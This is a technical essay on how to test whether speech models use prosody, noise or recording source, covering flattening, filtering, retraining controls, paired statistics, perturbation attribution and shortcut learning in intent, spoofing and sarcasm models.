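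The model trained on flattened speech gives even clearer evidence that unfamiliar sound lowers scores. Its score falls from 32.37 on flattened speech to 26.72 on natural speech, a loss of 5.65 points. Natural speech has the same words plus variation in pitch and loudness, so missing information can't explain the loss. The model does worse only because the speech differs from what it was trained on. A similar mismatch could explain most of the 7.15-point loss in the other direction.

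The verified questions give a less lopsided result. The naturally trained model scores 36.01 on natural speech and 30.01 on flattened speech, and the model trained on flattened speech scores 33.42. The drop is

36.01 − 30.01 = 6.00 points,

and

36.01 − 33.42 = 2.59 points

remain after retraining, or 43%. So on the questions that the passages definitely answer, nearly half of the loss persists.

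The estimates of the remaining loss come from only three seeds, so they aren't very precise. Based on the reported standard deviations, a rough 95% interval runs from −2 to 4 points on the full test set and from about 1 to 4 points on the verified questions. These intervals account for variation between training runs but not for the choice of questions, and the verified subset has only 408 questions. Both results are compatible with a small benefit from pitch and loudness.

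### What retraining can't tell

Retraining shows how much a *new* model can do without the cue. It doesn't show whether the original model used it.

Suppose that in a set of French commands, every question begins with "est-ce que" and ends with a rise in pitch. One model has learned to recognise questions from the rise, and another from the words. On flattened speech, the first model misses the questions because the rise is gone. The second might miss just as many because the monotone impairs its recognition of the words. If the tester retrains both models on flattened speech, both learn to use "est-ce que" and recover completely. Their scores would then be the same in every condition, even though only the first model originally relied on pitch.

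*Rethinking Explanation Evaluation under the Retraining Scheme* (2025) criticizes the image method because retraining fits the network to whatever information is left, including information the original network had not used, so accuracy can be unexpectedly high. The small remainder on Chi and colleagues' test set therefore means that this task can largely be done without pitch and loudness variation. This is not very surprising, since most answers are names, places and dates in articles read aloud. The same result would be much more surprising on matched-content pairs.

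A loss that persists after retraining is somewhat stronger evidence of prosody use, because the natural model must have got something from the sound that the retrained one could not. But with WavLM frozen, this could include information about words. If flattening makes WavLM assign the same unit to two vowels it used to distinguish, retraining Longformer won't enable it to tell them apart. Testers who want to attribute the remaining loss to prosody should retrain the whole network, or at least show that the units still identify the words.

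Copy synthesis, which rebuilds speech with its own pitch and intensity, would have helped explain the other part of the loss. If the naturally trained model had scored about 26 on this speech, the software would have caused most of the 7.15-point drop. If it had scored near 33, the main possible causes would have been lost prosody and the model's unfamiliarity with monotone speech.

### What remains below 300 Hz

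The model trained and tested on filtered speech scored 18.49, about three times the chance level. Chi and colleagues take this as evidence that prosody alone can guide a model towards the answer. How much of the score is due to prosody depends on how many words are still recognizable after filtering.

A voice at 210 Hz has only its fundamental below 300 Hz, and a voice at 120 Hz has one further harmonic. A listener hears a muffled hum, but its strength still varies somewhat with the vowel, and it stops during sounds like "s" and "t". A network with enough training can apparently recognise words from these patterns, since Chi and colleagues' recogniser got at least 42.5% of the words in the test set right. It got more than half right on the verified subset, where its word error rate was 44.5%.

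They argue that residual words are not the whole explanation. As they raised the cut-off from 200 to 400 Hz, the recogniser's word error rate fell from 80.3% to 49.2%, but the question-answering score hardly changed. If the score depended on words, it should have risen. This argument is reasonable, but the recogniser was trained on filtered speech, while the question-answering model received its units from a frozen WavLM that may not have captured the additional sound.

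Another of their experiments, which paired the verified passages with random questions, suggests a larger role for words. Scores fell from 36.01 to 17.09 on natural speech, from 33.42 to 17.26 on flattened speech and from 18.29 to 9.77 on filtered speech. Even with an irrelevant question, the models could find stretches that looked or sounded like answers, perhaps because speakers emphasise names and dates. But on filtered speech, 8.5 of the 12.3 points above chance depended on having the right question. It is hard to see how melody could connect a question about a bridge to the phrase that names its designer, but words repeated in the question and the passage could, even if filtering reduces them to a pattern in the hum.

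Tests of intent should therefore treat filtered speech as speech with most of its words removed. A tester who uses it should train a recogniser on it and report how many words are left. Filtering natural utterances also gives the model a signal unlike ordinary speech, so the score of 10.04 for the model trained on natural speech doesn't measure how much it uses prosody.

### Training on speech with and without words

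In their second set of experiments, Chi and colleagues tested whether a model uses prosody when it also has the words. They trained models on all the filtered speech plus 0%, 5% or 100% of the natural and flattened sets, and tracked the loss (the quantity that training is meant to reduce) on all three kinds of speech.

When trained only on filtered speech, the model learned to answer from it. The researchers then added 5% of the natural set and 5% of the flattened set, so that about a tenth of the training data had intelligible words. The losses on natural and flattened speech fell quickly and soon approached the loss on filtered speech. With equal amounts of all three, those two losses fell even faster, while the loss on filtered speech stayed higher than in the runs with fewer intelligible words. From this, the researchers conclude that models rely mainly on words, which they suggest are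 a more direct route to the answer.

The results show that a model learns from words very quickly. They are less direct evidence about prosody in ordinary speech, because the comparison is between clear words and a muffled hum. A model could learn mainly from words and still use a final rise in pitch to choose between two answers that the words allow.

The model trained on equal amounts of all three would permit a more direct test. It was trained on both natural and flattened speech, so unfamiliarity with either would not explain a difference in its answers, and both contain the words. If it gave better answers to the natural versions of the same recordings, it would be using pitch or loudness in addition to the words. For a home assistant, one could train on natural and flattened commands and then test on both versions of matched-content pairs. However, flattened training data may teach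 the model to ignore pitch, since half the commands have no pitch variation to use. If the mixed model shows no benefit from natural pitch, a model trained only on natural speech might still rely on it.

### Comparing two versions of the same recording

Each recording exists in both versions, so the analysis should compare them recording by recording. This removes the variation that comes from some utterances being harder than others. *RIR-Mega-Speech* (2026) tested a recogniser on clean and altered versions of 1,500 utterances and found a word error rate of 5.20% on the clean versions and 7.70% on the altered ones. The paired difference was 2.50 points, with a 95% interval from 2.06 to 2.98. If the two scores had come from different utterances, their separate intervals would imply a range of about 1.6 to 3.4 for the difference, nearly twice as wide.

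For intents, where each answer is right or wrong, the usual paired test is McNemar's. Let b be the number of recordings that the model gets right only in the first version, and c the number that it gets right only in the second. Then

χ² = (b − c)² / (b + c),

and a value above 3.84 is significant at the 5% level. Recordings that the model gets right or wrong in both versions don't count. When b + c is small, below about 25, it is safer to calculate the exact probability of such an uneven split between b and c, as one would for a series of coin tosses.

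McNemar's test treats the recordings as independent, so repeated speakers can mislead it just as they can mislead a correlation. Liu and Peng (2019), in *Statistical Testing on ASR Performance via Blockwise Bootstrap*, offer a remedy that also works for concept error rates. The tester draws speakers at random, with replacement, until there are as many as in the original set. Some speakers will appear twice and others not at all. For each draw, the tester takes all the recordings of those speakers in both versions and computes

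Δ = Σ(errors after flattening − errors after copy synthesis) / Σ(reference concepts).

After a few thousand draws, the middle 95% of the values form the interval.

Resampling single utterances can badly understate uncertainty when errors are correlated. Liu and Peng simulated two recognisers whose errors were correlated within groups of 30 utterances. In their most strongly correlated case, the 95% interval from resampling single utterances contained the true difference only 41.2% of the time, while the interval from resampling whole groups contained it 95.9% of the time. On real meeting recordings, resampling by group more than doubled the standard error, from 0.067 to 0.153 points.

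That simulation had 100 groups, however, and the method depends on having many. With the eleven speakers of the French study, the interval would be rough. A sign-flip test is a useful addition when there are few speakers. Geng, Ji and Xu (2026), in *Text Scores Do Not Establish Performance on Lexically Non-Diagnostic Speech Tasks*, used one with 16 speakers to test whether storing an audio model's parameters less precisely made it worse at recognising emotions. They calculated the change in accuracy for each speaker. If the compression had no effect, each change would be as likely to be positive as negative, so they went through all 2¹⁶ = 65,536 combinations of signs and counted how often the average was at least as far from zero as the observed one. For one version of the model, accuracy fell by 3.71 points (p = 0.0148). With five speakers, this two-sided test can never reach p < 0.05, because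 even if all five change in the same direction, p is 2/32, or 0.0625. With six speakers, the smallest possible value is 0.031.

### Subtracting the effect of the software

Write E for the error rate in each condition. The flattening effect is E_flat − E_original, the copy-synthesis effect is E_copy − E_original, and the difference between them is

(E_flat − E_original) − (E_copy − E_original) = E_flat − E_copy.

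Subtracting the effect of copy synthesis from the effect of flattening cancels out the original recordings, so the test is a paired comparison between flattened and copy-synthesised speech. A significant effect of flattening and a non-significant effect of copy synthesis would not show that the two effects differ. The effect might be three points for flattening (p = 0.04) and two points for copy synthesis (p = 0.10), and the one-point difference could easily be chance.

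The original recordings are still worth testing. If copy synthesis alone doubles the error rate, the model is no longer working normally, and a further change of one or two percentage points is weak evidence of how it behaves on real speech. Subtracting the error rate on copy-synthesised speech from the rate on flattened speech also assumes that resynthesis damages both equally. If artefacts increase with the size of the pitch change, speech that has been flattened and then restored to its original pitch is a stricter comparison than copy synthesis.

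To show that an effect is negligible, testers have to choose, before looking at the results, the largest effect that would not matter, and then find that the whole interval for the measured effect lies within that bound. An interval that includes zero isn't sufficient. Geng and colleagues report that another version of the model lost 1.17 points, with an interval from −2.73 to +0.20, and call this difference unresolved.

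The bound has to suit the test set. If only a tenth of the commands are ambiguous without pitch, losing pitch can lower accuracy by at most five points, so with a five-point bound even total reliance on pitch would count as negligible. A one-point bound would be more sensible there. The bound could be larger on a set made up only of matched-content pairs.

### An invented test

The numbers in this example are invented. Twelve speakers each record 100 commands with two concepts per command, which makes 2,400 reference concepts. Before the test, the tester decides that a difference of less than two percentage points in concept error rate would not matter. An end-to-end model makes 480 concept errors (20%) on the original recordings, 600 (25%) after copy synthesis and 672 (28%) after flattening.

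Flattening seems to cost eight points, but rebuilding the sound already costs five. Only three points, or 72 errors, could be due to the missing pitch. For the twelve speakers, the additional errors after flattening compared with copy synthesis are

30, 24, 17, 12, 8, 5, 2, −1, −3, −5, −7 and −10.

Two speakers account for 54 of the 72 errors, and five had fewer errors with flat pitch. Resampling the speakers gives an interval from about −0.4 to 6.4 points, which includes zero and extends well beyond two points. The tester can therefore conclude neither that flattening did harm nor that its effect is negligible.

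If the tester had resampled single commands, the interval would have looked much more convincing. It would run from 1.3 to 4.7 points if the change in errors from one version to the other has a standard deviation of 0.6 per command. McNemar's test on the intents could mislead in the same way. If the model gets 90 intents right only after copy synthesis and 60 only after flattening, then χ² = 30²/150 = 6, which is nominally significant, but most of the difference may again come from two voices.

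The tester then trains a new model on flattened commands. Its concept error rate on flattened test speech is 21%, which eliminates seven of the eight points of added error. Because copy synthesis had already accounted for five of the eight points, the original model's reliance on pitch can explain at most part of this recovery. The best next step would be to record more people. With 48 speakers who varied as much as these twelve, the interval around a three-point difference would shrink to about 1.3 to 4.7. That interval would exclude zero but would still be too wide to show whether the effect exceeds the two-point bound.

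### Reading the controls together

In the table below, "worse" means that the interval for the change excludes zero, and "unchanged" means that it lies within a bound chosen in advance.

| Copy synthesis compared with original | Flattened compared with copy synthesis | Words in flattened speech | New model trained and tested on flattened speech | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| worse | unchanged | any result | any result | The model reacts to the software. There is no sign that it relies on pitch. |
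| unchanged | worse, but only where words are wrong | worse | any result | Pitch may help the model recognise words, as in claim (b), or flattening damaged the words. |
| unchanged | worse | unchanged | recovers | The model relied on pitch and other cues can replace it, or the monotone disturbed it. |
| unchanged | worse | unchanged | stays worse | The model relied on pitch, and nothing else in the speech fully replaces it. |
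| unchanged | unchanged | unchanged | unchanged | Pitch variation matters little to this model on this speech. |
| any result | interval includes zero but exceeds the bound | any result | any result | The test is too small to decide. |

The fourth row applies only if the tester retrained the whole network and the new training went as well as the old. Chi and colleagues' results on the full test set resemble the third row, but without results for the copy-synthesis column, they could also fit the first.

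With matched-content pairs, the fourth row would support claim (d), that pitch decides between intents, provided the original model classified both recordings correctly in most pairs. If the new model recovers on such pairs, something other than pitch must distinguish the two recordings, and the tester should then measure their durations, pauses and loudness. To separate the two explanations in the third row, the tester can replace the pitch contour with a natural one that fits the other intent, instead of a flat line, so that the speech no longer sounds robotic.

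## Varying noise, speed, reverberation and recording source

Besides changing pitch, a tester can use software to speed up the same commands, add the echo of a room or mix in the sound of a vacuum cleaner. The property whose alteration reduces performance most isn't necessarily the one the model relies on most. But applying some of these changes to recordings of one intent and not another can reveal whether a model chooses intents by the way a recording was made.

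### Perturbation attribution

Perturbation attribution scores a property of a recording by how far the model's confidence drops when that property changes. The definition here comes from Pastor, Koudounas and colleagues (2023), in *Explaining Speech Classification Models via Word-Level Audio Segments and Paralinguistic Features*. Let f(k | x) be the probability that the model gives to its predicted answer k for recording x. The tester chooses a property p, such as the noise level, and makes t altered versions x̃₁, …, x̃ₜ. The score is

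r(p) = f(k | x) − (1/t) Σ f(k | x̃ᵢ).

Suppose a model gives "bedroom" a probability of 0.95 on the original recording, and 0.90, 0.60 and 0.15 at three levels of noise. The mean of the last three is 0.55, so the score for noise is 0.95 − 0.55 = 0.40. A score near zero means the changes made little difference on average, and a negative score means they made the model more confident.

Pastor and colleagues use the example "Turn up the bedroom heat", from Fluent Speech Commands. Their model, a version of wav2vec 2.0, separately predicts the action ("increase"), the object ("heat") and the location ("bedroom"), and it got all three right. The table shows the scores for this command and the averages over the dataset.

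| Answer | Pitch lowered | Pitch raised | Shortened | Lengthened | Reverberation | Noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "increase" | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.19 | 0.04 | 0.74 | 0.54 |
| "heat" | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.86 |
| "bedroom" | 0.02 | 0.00 | 0.03 | 0.01 | 0.20 | 0.97 |
| Average, action | 0.04 | 0.03 | 0.13 | 0.09 | 0.27 | 0.59 |
| Average, object | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.07 | 0.05 | 0.17 | 0.69 |
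| Average, location | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.06 | 0.04 | 0.11 | 0.35 |

Average scores are 0.01–0.04 for pitch shifts, 0.04–0.13 for changes of speed, 0.11–0.27 for reverberation and 0.35–0.69 for noise. Pastor and colleagues conclude that noise affects the model's predictions throughout the dataset and that the pitch changes they made generally don't. The scores support both conclusions, but they don't show that the model relies on noise most and on pitch least.

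### Why the scores don't rank reliance

The score depends on which alterations the tester chooses. For example, a model might give the right answer a probability of 1 when the speech is at least 20 decibels stronger than the noise, and 0 otherwise. Noise would then score 0.25 if the tester used signal-to-noise ratios of 40, 30, 20 and 10 decibels, but 0.75 with ratios of 20, 10, 5 and 0. The paper doesn't state how large its pitch shifts were or how loud its noise was, and even if it did, nobody would know what size of pitch shift is equivalent to a given level of noise.

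Averaging can also hide which versions of a recording produce the effect. Shortening the example command scores only 0.19 for "increase", but a plot of the separate versions shows that the large drops came when the recording lasted 55–70% of its original length (1.1–1.4 seconds for a two-second command). Testing only mild changes of speed would have shown almost no effect.

Noise also hides words. Pastor and colleagues measured the importance of each word by silencing it and recording the drop in probability. Silencing "bedroom" lowered the probability of the right location by 0.997, and noise lowered it by 0.97. For the action, the drops were 0.545 from silencing "up" and 0.54 from noise. The match is partly luck, because the noise score is an average over several levels, but one would expect similar drops if the model could not recognise the words in noise. Reverberation can hide words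 too, since each sound lingers into the next. Perhaps it blurred the short word "up" and left "heat" recognisable.

The pitch shifts left the intonation in place. Raising a recording by two semitones multiplies every F0 value by about 1.12, so a final rise from 180 to 250 Hz becomes a rise from 202 to 281 Hz. The interval is the same, and the recording sounds like the same question from a higher voice. Flattening would have removed the rise. The low scores therefore show that this model is not very sensitive to how high a voice is, but they don't show whether it responds to a rise or a fall. Changing the speed of a whole recording has a similar limitation, because a syllable that was twice as long as its neighbour is still twice as long.

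Even a flattened version might have scored close to zero here, since word counts alone are enough to classify every command in this dataset. When a probability is already near 1, a large change in the evidence may barely move it. Log odds, log[f / (1 − f)], avoid this problem because they have no upper limit. For example, if flattening the pitch lowers the log odds of the right answer from 10 to 7, the probability falls from 0.99995 to 0.9991, and the score is 0.001. The same drop of 3 from a starting value of 1 lowers the probability from 0.73 to 0.12, and the score is 0.61, although the model responds equally strongly to pitch in both cases. Differences in log odds would be a better basis for comparing sentences, but they still wouldn't make a semitone comparable with a decibel.

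### Putting the cues on a common scale

One way to compare different alterations is to make them equally harmful to word recognition. The tester increases each alteration until a recogniser's word error rate has risen by a fixed amount, say five percentage points, and then compares their effects on intent predictions.

Suppose noise, faster speech and reverberation have all reached this level, and intent accuracy falls by four points with noise or faster speech and by nine with reverberation. Lost words probably explain most of the drop in the first two conditions, but reverberation has had a further effect. It might have filled in pauses that the model was using, which the tester could check by shortening those pauses in clean speech.

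Two alterations can produce the same word error rate by removing different words, and losing "the" matters less than losing "bedroom". Matching the error rate on the words that carry concepts would be safer. The tester can also check whether the intents still differ in recordings where none of those words changed.

This scale doesn't work for alterations that leave the words intact. A moderate pitch shift may never raise word error by five points, and a shift large enough to do so would no longer resemble ordinary speech. The tester can instead ask listeners to compare how strong the changes sound. Each listener hears the original command, a version with altered pitch and a version with altered speed, and chooses the version that changed more. The tester adjusts the alterations until the choices split evenly. The two changes are then about equally noticeable to people, and the tester can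 compare their effects on the model.

A model clearly differs from human listeners if it reacts strongly to one change but not to another that they find equally noticeable. This doesn't show which cue the model relies on more in everyday use, because speakers may vary their speed a great deal from one command to the next and their pitch very little, or the reverse.

With either scale, the tester should publish the result at every step. A curve of these results shows whether the model fails gradually or suddenly, whereas a single average depends mostly on which steps the tester chose.

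### Robustness and reliance are different things

A model *relies* on noise if it uses the noise as evidence for a particular answer. For example, if the television was on in every training recording of "turn down the volume", the model might learn to associate television noise with this request. The noise would then make the model more accurate on such requests and less accurate on others. By contrast, a model that misses "bedroom" because a vacuum cleaner drowned it out lacks *robustness* to noise rather than relying on it.

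Rubio, Bello and colleagues (2026), in *An Intervention-Based Framework for Shortcut Diagnosis in Spoofing Countermeasures*, make a related distinction between domain shifts and shortcuts in detectors of fake speech. In a domain shift, the test recordings differ from the training recordings in a way unrelated to the right answer, such as the telephone line, and most models do worse. For a shortcut to exist, some incidental property must correlate with the right answer in the training data, and the model must encode that property.

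Rubio and colleagues note that a drop in performance under added noise is ambiguous, because the noise may hide evidence the model should use. They consider changing the parts of a recording without speech a much cleaner test. In one experiment, they added four seconds of silence before the fake recordings only. The error score of a detector trained on recordings with their original silences rose from 0.004 to about 0.26. For another detector, whose training included trimmed silences among other alterations, the score rose from 0.203 to about 0.30.

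The first detector's cost rose by about 0.26 (6,373%) and the second's by 0.10 (49%), so the difference between the two increases is much smaller in absolute terms than in relative terms. The second detector still had the higher cost afterwards. Adding the silence may also have removed some speech. The detectors take inputs of about four seconds, so if Rubio and colleagues cut the recordings to length after adding the silence, hardly any speech would have been left.

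A test for a home assistant could avoid this by adding a faint household noise to the existing gap before each command and changing nothing else. The words would stay as clear and the pauses as long as before, so if the predicted intent changed, misheard words would be an unlikely cause.

### Vacuum cleaners and televisions in the French recordings

Desot and colleagues compared their two systems on 204 commands with labelled background noise.

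| Noise | Commands | Pipeline word error rate | Pipeline concept error rate | End-to-end word error rate | End-to-end concept error rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 204 | 38.58% | 57.80% | 57.53% | 39.73% |
| Vacuum cleaner | 108 | 57.00% | 77.62% | 59.00% | 53.79% |
| Radio and television | 75 | 20.31% | 35.77% | 56.31% | 25.94% |
| Fan | 21 | 14.74% | 32.69% | 65.36% | 26.92% |

The end-to-end model's concept error rate is about four points lower than the other system's on the whole test set, 18 points lower on these commands, and 24 points lower when the vacuum cleaner is running. The two systems have almost the same word error rate with the vacuum cleaner on, so the end-to-end model evidently depends less on getting the transcript right.

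Prosody might be one reason, but a simpler one is that the end-to-end model can use partly masked words. If noise covers part of "lumière", the rest may be enough for the model to mark a device even though it misspells the word. In the pipeline, the second module receives only the recogniser's incorrect transcription.

These results measure robustness to noise that happened to be present during recording, and nobody compared the same command with and without it. The end-to-end model's concept error rate with the radio or television on (25.94%) is lower than its rate on the whole test set (32.12%), and the pipeline's word error rate is also slightly lower than usual. Television noise is unlikely to help, so these commands were probably easier. People may also have raised their voices over the vacuum cleaner.

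Some groups are tiny. Women spoke only four commands with a fan running, and on these the end-to-end model had a concept error rate of 0% and the pipeline about 50%. Desot and colleagues found that the end-to-end model did much worse on noisy commands from women (54.38%) than from men (34.05%). They suggest that acoustic features influence this model late in its processing. But based on the counts for each type of noise, 63% of the women's noisy commands were recorded with the vacuum cleaner running, compared with 49% of the men's. That can explain part of the gap, and with eleven participants in all, a few voices could explain much of the rest.

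### Adding noise under control

A controlled test begins with quiet recordings and adds the same clip of noise to all of them at fixed signal-to-noise ratios:

SNR = 10 log₁₀(P_speech / P_noise),

where P is average power. At 10 decibels the speech has ten times the power of the noise, and at 0 decibels they are equal. The tester should measure P_speech only while the person is talking. If the measurement includes pauses, a hesitant command will appear weaker and receive quieter noise, so the noise level will depend on the prosody.

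Noise added after recording doesn't change how the speaker talks. To study raised voices too, the tester can play the noise to speakers through headphones, so that they talk over it while the microphone records only the voice. Each speaker gives the same command in a normal voice and in a raised one, and the tester prepares both recordings with and without added noise. If the predicted intent differs between the two clean recordings, something about the voice caused the change. The French recordings can't be used to separate the effects of voice and noise, because the raised voice and the vacuum cleaner always occurred together.

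A tester can find out whether a model will use noise as evidence by adding noise to one intent in training and to the other in testing. Researchers have tried this design on detectors of fake speech. Shim, González Hautamäki and colleagues (2023), in *How to Construct Perfect and Worse-than-Coin-Flip Spoofing Countermeasures*, added white noise to only the real speech or only the fakes, at a random signal-to-noise ratio between 0 and 30 decibels. Sahidullah, Shim and colleagues (2026), in *Shortcut Learning in Binary Classifier Black Boxes*, extended the experiment to more combinations. The results below are for one of their neural detectors. The equal error rate is the error rate at the setting where the detector rejects real speech as often as it accepts fakes, so guessing gives 50%.

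| Noise in training | Noise in testing | Equal error rate |
|---|---|---|
| none | all speech | 14.71% |
| all speech | all speech | 4.05% |
| real speech only | real speech only | 0.22% |
| fakes only | fakes only | 0.01% |
| real speech only | fakes only | 99.82% |
| fakes only | real speech only | 99.95% |

The 14.71% error rate shows imperfect robustness, because the detector was trained without added noise and does worse when all the test speech is noisy. The last four rows show reliance on noise. The detector is nearly perfect when the noise goes with the same class in training and testing, but nearly every answer is wrong when the noise switches classes. Noise that merely hid the speech would push the error rate towards 50%, so an error rate close to 100% means that the detector is using the noise to choose the class.

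The same detector relied much less on loudness. When Sahidullah and colleagues reset the volume of one class to a random level and then switched classes, the error rate was only 7.79% or 9.88%. But the random levels may overlap with those in the unaltered recordings, which would make volume a poor cue for any detector.

For a home assistant, the tester could add vacuum cleaner noise to every *set_device* command in training and leave the *check_device* questions clean, then test the model once with the noise on the commands and once with it on the questions. A second model, trained with the noise on half the recordings of each intent, would show how much the noise hurts performance when it carries no information about intent. Sahidullah and colleagues studied only two classes, so the simplest way to test eight intents is in pairs.

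This experiment shows what a model will learn when the tester plants the connection, but a model already in use may not have learned any such connection. To check, the tester can add noise to the test recordings of one intent at a time and see which errors appear. The fake-speech detector trained without added noise had an equal error rate of 13.27% when only the real test speech was noisy, but 1.06% when only the fake speech was. Noise evidently shifted its scores toward "fake". Similarly, if vacuum noise made the assistant mistake questions for commands but never commands for questions, that would suggest it treats the noise as a sign of a command.

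### When synthetic speech meant a command

The French training data accidentally contained a connection like this. It included 77,481 synthetic commands but only 1,412 utterances from a collection of real voice commands. The non-command examples came from real conversations. A model could therefore do well in training by learning that synthetic speech contains a command and real speech usually doesn't.

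Desot and colleagues came across the consequences while testing unfamiliar vocabulary. They needed spoken versions of test sentences with replaced words, so they generated them with the same synthesiser that had produced the training commands. For comparison, they also synthesised the unchanged test sentences.

| Score | Real test speech | Synthetic test speech |
|---|---|---|
| End-to-end word error rate | 46.50% | 39.30% |
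| End-to-end concept error rate | 32.12% | 25.00% |
| End-to-end intent F1 | 74.57% | 53.70% |
| Pipeline intent F1 | 84.21% | 83.34% |

On synthetic speech, the end-to-end system recognised more words and made fewer concept errors, as expected with a clean and familiar voice, but its intent score fell by almost 21 points. Missed words can't explain the drop, because the system missed fewer of them. The pipeline used the end-to-end recogniser's transcripts of the synthetic speech and its intent score hardly changed, which confirms that the transcripts were good enough for inferring intent.

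Desot and colleagues trace the fall to the "no command" class, which contained only real speech in training and makes up 61% of the test utterances. If F1 roughly follows the share of correct answers, a fall of 21 points means about 1,400 more errors, equal to a third of that class's test utterances. They take the result as further evidence that acoustic features matter even at the model's later decision stages. This evidence is good, and it is the clearest sign in the study that sound affects the choice of intent.

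However, the relevant property is whether the speech came from a person or a synthesiser, which concerns the recording's source rather than how a speaker expressed a request. The model can depend on this property and still be unable to distinguish "La fenêtre est ouverte" spoken as a question from the same words spoken as a statement.

This shortcut also casts doubt on the study's claim that the end-to-end model is robust to new vocabulary. When Desot and colleagues replaced up to 26% of the words in the synthetic test speech, including the opening keywords, the pipeline's intent score fell from 83.34% to 65.03%, while the end-to-end model's fell only from 53.70% to 51.43%. But a model that decides largely by the voice would also be little affected by new words, and the pipeline still scored well above the end-to-end model.

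The shortcut may also have hurt the model on real speech. If a real voice usually meant "no command" in training, the model could have labelled some real commands as "no command", which would help explain why its intent score of 74.57% was below the pipeline's. Desot and colleagues suggest instead that their software, built for transcription, works too locally to classify a whole utterance. Counting the real commands labelled as "no command" would help decide between these explanations.

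A version of the class-swapping experiment could also be run on the existing model without retraining. One test set would combine synthetic commands with real conversation, as in training, and the other would combine real commands with synthetic conversation. If the model bases its decision on whether the speech is synthetic or real, it should do very well on the first set and very badly on the second. Adding synthetic conversation and more real commands to the training data should then shrink the gap.

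Real and synthetic speech differ in many ways, including the voice, background noise and room echo. The model could be recognising synthetic speech partly by its regular intonation. To check, the tester could produce the conversational sentences in the synthetic voice but copy the pitch, timing and loudness of the real speakers. If the model still classified these sentences as commands, the synthesiser's intonation could not be the reason. If it went back to "no command", the model would be using prosody, but to recognise synthetic speech rather than to infer intent.

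## Shifting prosody to push the model towards another answer

Testers who flatten or filter a recording, or add noise to it, usually count how many right answers the model loses. In a directed test, the tester gives a recording the prosody of a different intent and predicts which answer the model will switch to. For example, the tester could add a question's final rise to "La fenêtre est ouverte" spoken as a statement, and predict that the model will answer *check_device*. Chen and colleagues ran a directed test in 2026 on models that detect sarcasm. Their edits changed many answers, but the way they chose the utterances could alone have produced some of those changes.

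### Why direction helps

*Beyond Accuracy* (2020) proposes a set of tests for language models. It distinguishes invariance tests, where an edit should not change the answer, from directional expectation tests, where an edit should change the answer in a certain way.

Suppose a model chooses among eight intents, and resynthesis garbles 70 commands so badly that the model picks one of the seven wrong intents at random for each. About ten of its answers will match the wrong intent the tester named in advance. If 60 match, garbling is a poor explanation for the errors.

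But a model that can't recognize the words doesn't usually answer at random. Most utterances in the French test set contain no command, so such a model may default to "no command". The tester can guard against this by predicting changes in both directions. Giving a statement a question's contour should change the model's answer to "question", and the reverse swap should change it to "statement". A default answer could produce one of these changes but not both.

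When there are only two possible answers and the tester starts with utterances that the model got right, the direction of a new error doesn't help identify its cause, because any error will match the predicted answer. Sarcasm detection has only two answers, so this matters for the study by Chen and colleagues.

### The sarcasm study

Chen and colleagues tested Qwen2.5-Omni and Qwen3-Omni, two models that accept both speech and text. The material was 1,202 English utterances from sitcoms and 2,705 Mandarin ones from stand-up comedy, about half of them sarcastic. They cleaned the recordings with software to reduce noise and audience laughter, then gave the models five kinds of input:

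- the transcript alone;
- the speech alone;
- speech low-pass filtered at 300 Hz, with most of the words removed;
- the transcript with the full speech;
- the transcript with the filtered speech.

When Qwen3-Omni received the full speech as well as the transcript, its false alarms (sincere utterances labelled sarcastic) rose by 9.8% of all English samples and 8.6% of all Mandarin ones. Its misses fell by 7.5% of the English samples and 9.7% of the Mandarin ones. The model therefore detected more of the sarcasm, although the abstract says that audio adds false positives "without improving true positive detection". Mostly, though, the model became more likely to answer "sarcastic". Qwen2.5-Omni's errors on English hardly changed.

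To find out what triggered the false alarms, Chen and colleagues measured 66 acoustic features: 20 of F0, 17 of loudness, 15 of timing and 14 of voice quality. They compared sarcastic with sincere speech, and then two groups of sincere utterances. The models judged the first group sincere from the transcript alone but sarcastic when either kind of audio was added. They judged the second group sincere with both kinds of audio. The numbers below are Cohen's d, the difference between two group averages divided by the standard deviation.

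| Language | What marks sarcasm in the recordings | What marks the false alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Mandarin | more total pause time (0.80), longer utterances (0.76), more pitch peaks (0.74) | higher mean F0 (0.38), more irregular pauses (0.36), a longer longest pause (0.36) |
| English | higher peak loudness (0.47), lower median F0 (−0.40), longer utterances (0.32) | higher maximum F0 (0.27), wider F0 range (0.26), more pauses (0.22) |

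The differences in the last column are small. In English, only four of the 66 features separated false alarms from correct rejections at the 5% level, and about three would do so by chance. The English profile therefore needed an independent test.

Chen and colleagues edited sincere utterances that the models had correctly rejected. They used PSOLA to raise F0 by 8.8%, the average gap in mean F0 between the two Mandarin groups. They also made the English pauses 1.49 times as long and the longest Mandarin pauses 1.27 times as long. After these edits, the models called 19–41% of the Mandarin utterances and 34–61% of the English ones sarcastic, depending on the model and the input. In a reverse test, they shifted the pitch and pauses of false alarms towards those of correct rejections, and 29.5–56.3% of the answers changed to "not sarcastic".

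The original edits also flipped 4.7–17.1% of the answers from Google's Gemini 3 Flash Preview. Gemini's own false alarms had a partly different profile, with more energy and more variable loudness in Mandarin. Edits based on that profile raised the share of flipped answers by 21 percentage points on English speech without a transcript, but did not raise it on Mandarin speech.

### Do the models follow the wrong cues?

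Chen and colleagues conclude that the models respond to prosody but follow a stereotype of expressive speech, with high pitch and irregular pauses, rather than the cues that mark sarcasm in these recordings. This is convincing for pitch *if* pitch caused the models to change their answers, because the sarcastic English speakers had lower voices than the sincere ones, and mean F0 is not among the main markers of sarcasm in the Mandarin recordings.

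This argument is less convincing for pauses. Total pause time is the best marker of sarcasm in the Mandarin recordings, and lengthening a pause increases that total. It also makes the utterance longer, and sarcastic utterances were longer in both languages. If longer pauses caused most of the flipped answers, the models may have been responding partly to a real sign of sarcasm.

The English edit also didn't match the profile it was meant to test. The false alarms had more pauses, but Chen and colleagues lengthened existing pauses instead of adding new ones, to keep the speech natural.

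### How selection produces flips

The main test used only utterances that the models had initially answered correctly, so any disturbance could only add errors. Measuring how many errors the disturbance alone adds would require running the models again on the original recordings and on copy-synthesised ones. The paper and its appendices contain neither baseline.

A speech recogniser's character error rate rose by only 1.7 points on the edited English speech and hardly changed on the Mandarin. But an automatic estimate of audio quality, on a scale from 1 to 5, fell by 0.30 in English and 0.17 in Mandarin. The edits left most of the words recognisable but did some damage to the audio, and nobody measured how many answers changed because of it.

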